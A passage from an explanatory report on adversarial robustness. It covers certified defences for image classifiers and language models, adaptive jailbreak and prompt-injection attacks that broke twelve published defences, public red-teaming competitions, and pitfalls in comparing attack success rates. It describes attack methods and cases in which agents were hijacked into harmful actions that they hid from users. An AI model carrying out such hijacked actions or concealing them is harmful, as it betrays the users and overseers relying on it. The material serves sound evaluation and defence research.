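Large radii need many samples. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the bound on *p* is 0.993, and R is 1.23 with σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to about 1.9. More noise also increases R, but it makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at radius 0.5 but only 12% at radius 3, using a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 44% for the larger radius.

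On a graphics card of the time, one certificate took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures. A prediction without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. However, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving a picture to a point where the vote is almost tied. A malware scanner built this way would need a rule for files it cannot classify.

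Certification is starting to require less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 certificates computed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than those that use diffusion models (image generators), although the diffusion methods still certify more of ImageNet. Training can also require a lot of computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains an estimator for the amount of noise, which took 63 hours on eight graphics cards for ImageNet.

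### The best certified results

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, SortNet, a Lipschitz network, has the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz methods as the state of the art at this limit. The highest accuracy measured with attacks for the same perturbation set is 73.71%, on RobustBench.

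These figures come from different networks, so the 33-point gap between them is closer to the accuracy lost by requiring a proof than to uncertainty about either network. SortNet labels only 54.84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader.

Certified accuracies look much better under the L2 norm, where researchers use small radii. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for its Lipschitz networks. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on additional synthetic images, and the two ImageNet rows describe separately trained networks.

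| Dataset | L2 radius | Unaltered pictures | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 0.14 is very small. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness level out of 255 moves the picture an L2 distance of 0.22. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had certified 37% of its 500 ImageNet pictures at radius 1. That is well above 22.4%, but the guarantee is statistical rather than absolute.

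High certified accuracy in L2 is also little evidence of robustness in L-infinity. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but its network kept only 21.0% accuracy under an L-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255. A network trained with IBP kept 35.4%, although it labels fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

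A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of a Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST digits at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Another common error is stopping the power method too early. The method approaches a layer's steepest slope from below, so stopping early underestimates the slope and makes the reported radii too large. A tester can look for such errors by attacking the certified inputs. A single successful attack inside a certified radius proves that something is wrong, apart from the rare sampling errors that smoothing allows.

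### Certificates for language models

Most language models rely on attention, a calculation in which each token's influence depends on the other tokens. Attention has no Lipschitz constant, because there is no limit on how steeply its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no network with attention layers whose certificates are as large as those of image networks. They mention a method for text classifiers in which the radius is a number of edits to the text.

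Most attempts to certify chatbots adapt smoothing. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate, which is the probability that the attack fails on most of the copies. With 11 copies, the defence works 98.8% of the time if the attack fails on each copy with probability 0.8, but only 25% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

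To obtain that first probability, the proof assumes that the attacker has added a string that stops working once *k* or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests, the success rate of two known attack methods fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that changing *k* or more characters will *probably* stop the attack, and estimates that probability by fitting a curve to the test results. This is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of a certificate, since a new attack might not follow the curve.

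*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees robustness to a limited number of changed tokens. The method makes copies of the input, randomly removing tokens from the part an attacker can change and keeping the rest fixed. For example, if each copy keeps 20 of 200 changeable tokens and the attacker changes six, about 53% of copies contain none of the changed tokens, so a unanimous vote cannot be overturned. If the attacker changes seven, the share falls to 47% and the guarantee no longer holds.

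Cheng and colleagues report that their defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3, an openly published model, from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% rate was measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could raise it. The certificate guarantees only that changing a few tokens in a given prompt will not alter the outcome. This is of limited use against a jailbreak, which the attacker can write from scratch. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) attempts to provide certificates for whole conversations, where the attacker has even more freedom.

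### The argument that certificates do not imply security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that even sound certificates for classifiers promise less than people think. Their argument has five main premises:

1. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is right.
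2. An attacked input can therefore have a certificate too. A classifier that gave every input the same label with probability 0.75 would have certificates everywhere and be useless. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) even measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the *wrong* label.
3. A certificate covers one kind of change. It usually excludes rotations, and it converts badly between norms. On a photograph with 150,528 values, an L2 certificate of 0.64 covers L-infinity changes of less than half a brightness level.
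4. Certificates can help attackers, because they show where no adversarial example exists and so where not to search.
5. People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

An attacked picture can also have a certificate, because a certificate shows only that the model's label is stable. An application in use has only the picture it received, so it cannot use the certificate to detect an attack. Certified accuracy is still valid, because a tester has the unaltered picture and its true label. If the model labels that picture correctly with a certificate of 0.64, every version within a distance of 0.64 also gets the right label, so none of them is an adversarial example.

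Certificates also give attackers only limited help. A valid certificate holds even if the attacker has read it, so reading it helps only with attacks beyond the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless advise restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model. They support their claim about complacency partly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that can turn into advertising. They report no cases of deployers becoming complacent because of a certificate.

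### What survives

Cullen and colleagues accept that incomplete protection is still protection, but they expect false confidence to outweigh that benefit. The case for certificates is stronger than this concession suggests, because researchers broke or weakened most of the defences described in the previous section, some within months, and a correct certificate could not have failed in that way. As long as the network's parameters stay the same, a certificate for a given input rules out every attack in its perturbation set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the developer retrains the network, the tester has to compute new certificates.

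Models with this permanent guarantee are currently less accurate under known attacks. Melis and colleagues' teacher keeps 41.99% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and its student 36.69%, so the teacher is the better choice against known attacks. The student is better only if someone finds an attack that lowers the teacher's accuracy by more than about six points. A new attack would have to lower the RobustBench leader's accuracy by 33 points to bring it below SortNet's certified 40.39%. That seems unlikely for an adversarially trained network, since Madry and colleagues' model lost only about three points between its 2018 evaluation and AutoAttack. Such a drop would be quite ordinary for an unfamiliar kind of defence, so a proof would be worth much more there.

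The objection about the perturbation set is the hardest to answer, because better proofs for the same set would not help. A certificate is valuable where something outside the model, such as a sensor, restricts the attacker to small changes. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, so a proof about small changes would exclude very few of the attacks that the filter will face.

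## Testing language models against adaptive attackers

Certificates for language models cover little, so most evidence about the models' robustness comes from attacks. These attacks are less reliable than Projected Gradient Descent is for classifiers, so a model's true robustness can be much lower than its measured robustness.

### Why attacks on text are harder to automate

Projected Gradient Descent relies on small steps. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate a gradient, which shows how to change these numbers to make a forbidden answer more likely. But most lists of numbers do not correspond to any token, so instead of taking a small step, the attacker has to jump to a real token nearby, where the effect may be quite different from what the gradient indicated.

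Open-ended outputs make it hard to tell whether an attack is making progress. As an attack on a classifier gets closer to success, the right label's margin over the other labels shrinks. But if a chatbot refuses a request and then refuses a reworded version, the attacker may not learn which wording was better. Automated attacks therefore use a substitute score, such as the probability the model assigns to the forbidden text or a rating by another language model. These scores can mislead. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attacking program learned to raise its score through meaningless repetition. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

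The tester also has to choose whether the attacker works within one conversation or starts a new one for each attempt. Within one conversation, the attacker can spread a request over many turns, but everything they have tried stays in the model's context. If they start a new conversation each time, they can still use what they learned from earlier attempts, while the model has no record of them. The same model can get quite different results in the two settings.

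### Four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores the model's responses, and uses the best candidates to produce the next batch. Four families of attack differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

| Family | Source of new candidates | Access needed | Example of a budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
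| Gradient | Calculations that suggest which tokens to swap | The model's parameters | 256,000 queries for one 20-token string |
| Search | A language model that rewrites promising earlier attempts | The model's outputs | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model that adjusts its own parameters after scored attempts | The model's outputs, and often its token probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per case |
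| Human | People who read the responses and revise their text | A normal user's view, sometimes with a log of the agent's actions | Over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

The gradient budget is for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known 2023 method that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. The other budgets come from experiments by Nasr and colleagues, who consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend the other three families.

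Simple programs were far better than people at finding adversarial examples for classifiers. But Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans regularly succeeded against language models where automated attacks had failed. In this respect, testing language models is closer to ordinary computer security, where skilled people find most new attacks with the help of programs.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

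Many developers and researchers test a language model with a static test set, a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Others run a published attack program with its usual settings and a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that neither is an adaptive test. Researchers working on image classifiers had made a similar mistake. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), a review of thirteen broken defences by Tramèr and colleagues, found that researchers often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

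In a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The papers that introduced these defences reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work and adapted them to it. For example, they gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

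| Type | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add text to the prompt that stresses the real task or discourages harmful answers | 99%, 95%, 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Change the model's parameters using examples of attacks | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Screen inputs or outputs with a separate classifier | 90%, 94%, 71%, 90% |
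| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | over 80%, 95% |

The twelve percentages do not form a ranking, because the tests used different tasks, models and attacks. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the defended model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

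Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however much computing that took. Some of their attacks also received more feedback than an outsider would get, such as a filter's confidence score. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop casual attackers, as they acknowledge in the case of filters. But their results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a static test set is poor evidence of robustness against someone who keeps trying.

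They left out one type of defence, which includes a system called CaMeL. An application with this design sets its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted data, so planted text cannot add a new action. This design would have blocked the attack in most of their scenarios. Such designs only suit some tasks, since an assistant often needs to read an email before it can choose an action. They are also part of the application, so their success would not show whether the model itself is robust.

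### Defences trained into the model

Only three of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, change the model itself. The other nine are safeguards, so an intrinsic test would not include them.

The effect of training is clearest for MetaSecAlign, because Nasr and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3 70B, the openly published model it started from. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do office and travel tasks while reading data that contains injections. No model in the table has a safeguard around it.

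| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's training appears to remove most of the weakness when tested with the static attack, but it removes almost none under search, although an attacker typically needs 37 queries instead of 14. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, has a perfect score on the static attack but fails in three quarters of the cases under search. Its median of 58 queries understates its robustness because it leaves out the cases that the search never broke.

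When a safeguard is added, the test measures the model and the safeguard together. With the PIGuard filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate under search fell from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. GPT-5 Mini's attack success rate was 75% both with and without the PromptGuard filter, so a tester who saw only the result with the filter could easily have credited it with the model's own resistance.

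Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the three trained defences with early adversarial training for images, which used a fixed set of weak examples. Training a language model against fresh attacks requires attackers that keep finding new kinds of attack, and current attack programs are not very good at this.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this directly. They ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's working attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods not used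 in training either copy.

The model trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute the pattern at least partly to repetition, since an attacking program that finds a successful trick tends to reuse it in different words. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a test by how many successful attacks it produces.

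The researchers also built a training system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attackers with about 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so it had not become safer by refusing to work.

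This result is much better than MetaSecAlign's 96%, although the two tests used different models, tasks and attackers. Defences have often looked strong in their designers' own tests, so an independent team needs to confirm PIPETTE's result by trying to break the defence.

### Human attackers and automated ones

The human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study competed online. Each attacker inserted text into a simulated agent's data, watched what the agent did, and revised the text if the attack failed. The organisers paid a prize for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encouraged people to keep looking for new attacks after someone had solved it.

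The human and search attacks overlapped in 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and in most cases a defence. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Up to about 500 people could try a scenario independently, while the search program had one run without restarts. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the program considerably, since its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than it did.

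The result therefore shows that a crowd found attacks that a single automated run missed, not that a typical person is better than a good program. A developer who publishes a model faces a crowd. A tester can get part of the benefit of a crowd by using several different automated attackers, but should not expect any automated attacker to replace people altogether, partly because a language model may refuse to write certain attacks.

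### One attempt compared with fifteen rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, describes a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. In each of 21 scenarios, the defending model had a task and a rule, such as keeping a password secret or judging a research paper on its merits. The attacking model wrote part of the text that the defender would read. If the attack failed, the attacker saw the response and tried again, up to 15 times, while the defender had no memory of the earlier attempts.

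The table shows how often the attacker succeeded in the 945 contests, 315 for each defender. Both columns come from the same recorded contests.

| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The first two models would have looked perfectly robust if the test had stopped after one attempt. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have produced more failures. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives a slightly different range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, but the same range for the first round, 0% to 1%.

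Jain and colleagues ran a control experiment on three scenarios to test whether more attempts alone could explain the increase. Both attackers had 15 attempts per contest. The one that could see its previous attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the one without this information succeeded in none of 36. In these scenarios, the attacker had to learn from its failed attempts to succeed.

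The defender's memory also affected how often attackers succeeded. In another experiment, they succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when each attempt opened a new session, but in 17 of 54 when the defender remembered the conversation. An email assistant that handles every message separately resembles the first case, because a suspicious email does not affect how it handles later ones.

Overall rates also hid large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a password 38 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. In the paper-reviewing task, Gemini accepted fabricated claims of authority 47 times and Claude never did. Anyone choosing between the two models for a product would need to know which of these failures matters there.

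Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from 62 successful contests to see whether successful attacks make a good static test. The texts worked in 67.2% of trials against the model originally attacked, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A static test set built from attacks on one model may therefore make another model look much more robust than it is.

Jain and colleagues revised the benchmark's scenarios during development, partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. This probably makes adaptation look more important than it would in a random selection of tasks. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests. The models had no real tools, and a failure meant a forbidden output such as a revealed password, so the benchmark is close to an intrinsic test.

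### Public competitions and independent tests of current models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a three-week public competition in prompt injection, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user in its final answer.

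Participants successfully attacked every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that these differences did not simply follow the models' general capability.

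Some rules raised the attack success rates and others lowered them. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The requirement to hide the attack excluded many successful hijackings. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not the attack was hidden, which is nearly twice its official rate. An owner worried about deleted files or leaked documents would probably want to know the higher number.

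After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Static test sets made from attacks on weak models are therefore especially likely to overestimate the robustness of the strongest models.

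The models in that competition date from 2025, and much of the public evidence on newer models comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Anthropic's Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The results usually give the probability that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds.

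*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from this benchmark that Anthropic published in July 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5.

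Gray Swan has since started a public tracker of its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of successful prompt injection, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

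Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, so they are more independent than a developer's own report. But it also works with developers, and built 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Some of the gap between open and closed models might come from safeguards outside the model. An open-weight model can run without any, but an outsider who tests a closed model through a paid interface can't be sure that the developer hasn't put a filter in front of it.

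### Static and adaptive rankings of the same models

Anthropic has also tested several of its models against an adaptive attacker. VentureBeat describes the test as 129 browser environments with an attacker that changes its approach in response to the model. In the table below, the second column comes from the Gray Swan benchmark and the third from the browser test. Anthropic reports the browser test's results without safeguards in the system card, or technical document, for Claude Opus 5. The models used extended thinking in the browser test, so they could reason at length before acting.

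| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker in a browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the worst result in one column and the best in the other. Claude Mythos 5 is almost as robust as Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark but far less robust in the browser test. The columns count different things, and the benchmark covers coding and other tasks as well as screen use, so adaptation may not be the only reason the rankings differ. Even so, someone who chose a model for a browser agent using only the first column could have chosen badly.

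Reports on Claude Opus 5 also show that a safeguard's result can be mistaken for the model's. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on an attack success rate of 0% in the 129 browser scenarios, measured with safeguards on. Without safeguards, the model's rate was 3.70%, which is low but does not suggest that training had solved the problem.

Results from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks on one type of input. Even if converted to a failure rate of 3.7%, this score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more robust than Claude Opus 4.8, whose failure rate was 31.5%, because only Anthropic's attacker could adapt.

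### The case that models are becoming more robust

Newer models often do better against the same attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the attacks and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 16%. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, the failure rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark and from 31.5% to 3.70% against the adaptive attacker. The drop against the adaptive attacker is the strongest evidence of improvement, because such an attacker can look for weaknesses that a fixed collection misses.

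The effort attackers need is also rising. The static attack already works on Llama-3.3 70B in a third of cases, while competition participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who has to make 200 attempts needs more resources and gives a deployer more chances to notice. The security researcher Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

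Testers are also using stronger attackers, so models may have become somewhat more robust even if attack success rates have stayed constant. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI announced an attacking model trained through self-play, after its latest models had reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak attacker that updates its parameters while it attacks. With 120 samples, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a method that keeps the best of many attempts.

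### The case that determined attackers still succeed

Some of the improvement on fixed collections may come from training on similar attacks. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks used against their own models in its competition so that they could make the models more robust. A later model may then do well on related attacks without being equally resistant to new ones. MetaSecAlign's results show how much a model's resistance to related attacks can exceed its resistance to new ones.

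Progress is also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark (20.0%) was almost the same as GPT-5.5's (20.8%). Claude Mythos 5 was barely better than Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser test. The open-weight models at the bottom of Gray Swan's tracker usually fail within 15 attacks.

In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. The increase should have slowed if participants had been exhausting a small supply of weaknesses, although they could also reuse a successful approach in new scenarios. Repeated attempts also had a large effect in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The difference between that 33.6% and Claude Opus 5's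 2.0% is not a measure of progress, because the benchmark changed in between.

The best closed models have probably become harder to hijack. At least part of the improvement is in the models themselves, because it appears in Anthropic's test without safeguards. The evidence is good for a few models and weak for the rest, and none of it supports the claim that a skilled attacker with enough time will fail. Even a low attack success rate can matter to a deployer whose agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

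Better evidence would come from giving the same adaptive attackers, including people who know the defence, the same budget against successive models. Anthropic's browser test comes closest, but the company was testing its own models. Gray Swan's relaunched public contest could add results from people outside the companies that build the models. It offers $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 in the earlier competition (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If attack success rates stay low despite the larger prizes, the case that models have really improved will be considerably stronger.

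## How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts or cases. It is easy to understand as a record of one test, but harder to interpret as evidence that one model is safer than another, because that claim covers attacks and requests outside the test.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two rates support such a claim and concludes that many published comparisons do not.

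### What the rate estimates

Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among future patients. If the 65% were measured at two years and the 40% at three, the comparison would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part.

An attack success rate is also an estimate of an unknown quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. It depends on three choices:

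- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as failures of the model
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one
- the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources

In practice, a tester uses a list of requests in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criteria, and either can be a poor substitute.

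Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates are meant to measure quantities worth comparing, for example three-year survival in both cases. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity. A larger sample doesn't help meet either condition, because it reduces only the variation due to chance.

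These conditions matter only for comparisons. A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, even if nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

### One response compared with 392

One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly published model. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89%, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had 31%.

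Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. Huang and colleagues collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge classified it as harmful or not. With GCG, they generated one response per request.

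The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and the 31% is a rough estimate of how often a single response is harmful. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one in 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 responses, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

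The 89% figure is still useful, since a real attacker can also query the model 392 times. GCG uses far more queries than that to search for each string, so it had the larger budget measured in queries. A fair comparison requires specifying which resource is equal for both methods.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful response among the 49 rose with temperature.

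As an extreme example, suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each request gets one response or 49. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance of success on each try, the rate for one response is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. In the real experiment, the chance of success at the higher temperature fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others.

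Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced a harmful response at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different judges. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and allows it many attempts should show that it beats simple repetition. Current models may give very different figures, but the effect can occur in any model whose responses to the same request vary.

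### Repeated attempts

Suppose a test with one attempt per case finds a success rate of 1%. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

But if the same 1% of cases always fail and the rest never do, the rate after 100 attempts is still 1%. The one-attempt test gives the same result for both models, so a tester has to attack each case several times to distinguish them.

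Real models fall between these extremes. The table compares measured rates with the rates we would expect if every case had the same chance of success on every attempt. The measurements come from The Decoder for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Schneier for Claude Opus 4.8 and CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if all cases were alike | Measured |
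| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The measured rates are lower because the vulnerable cases fail early and the remaining ones are harder. Converting a one-attempt rate into a 100-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how much the cases differ.

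Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a small number of attempts. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then about

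*C* × *N*^(−α),

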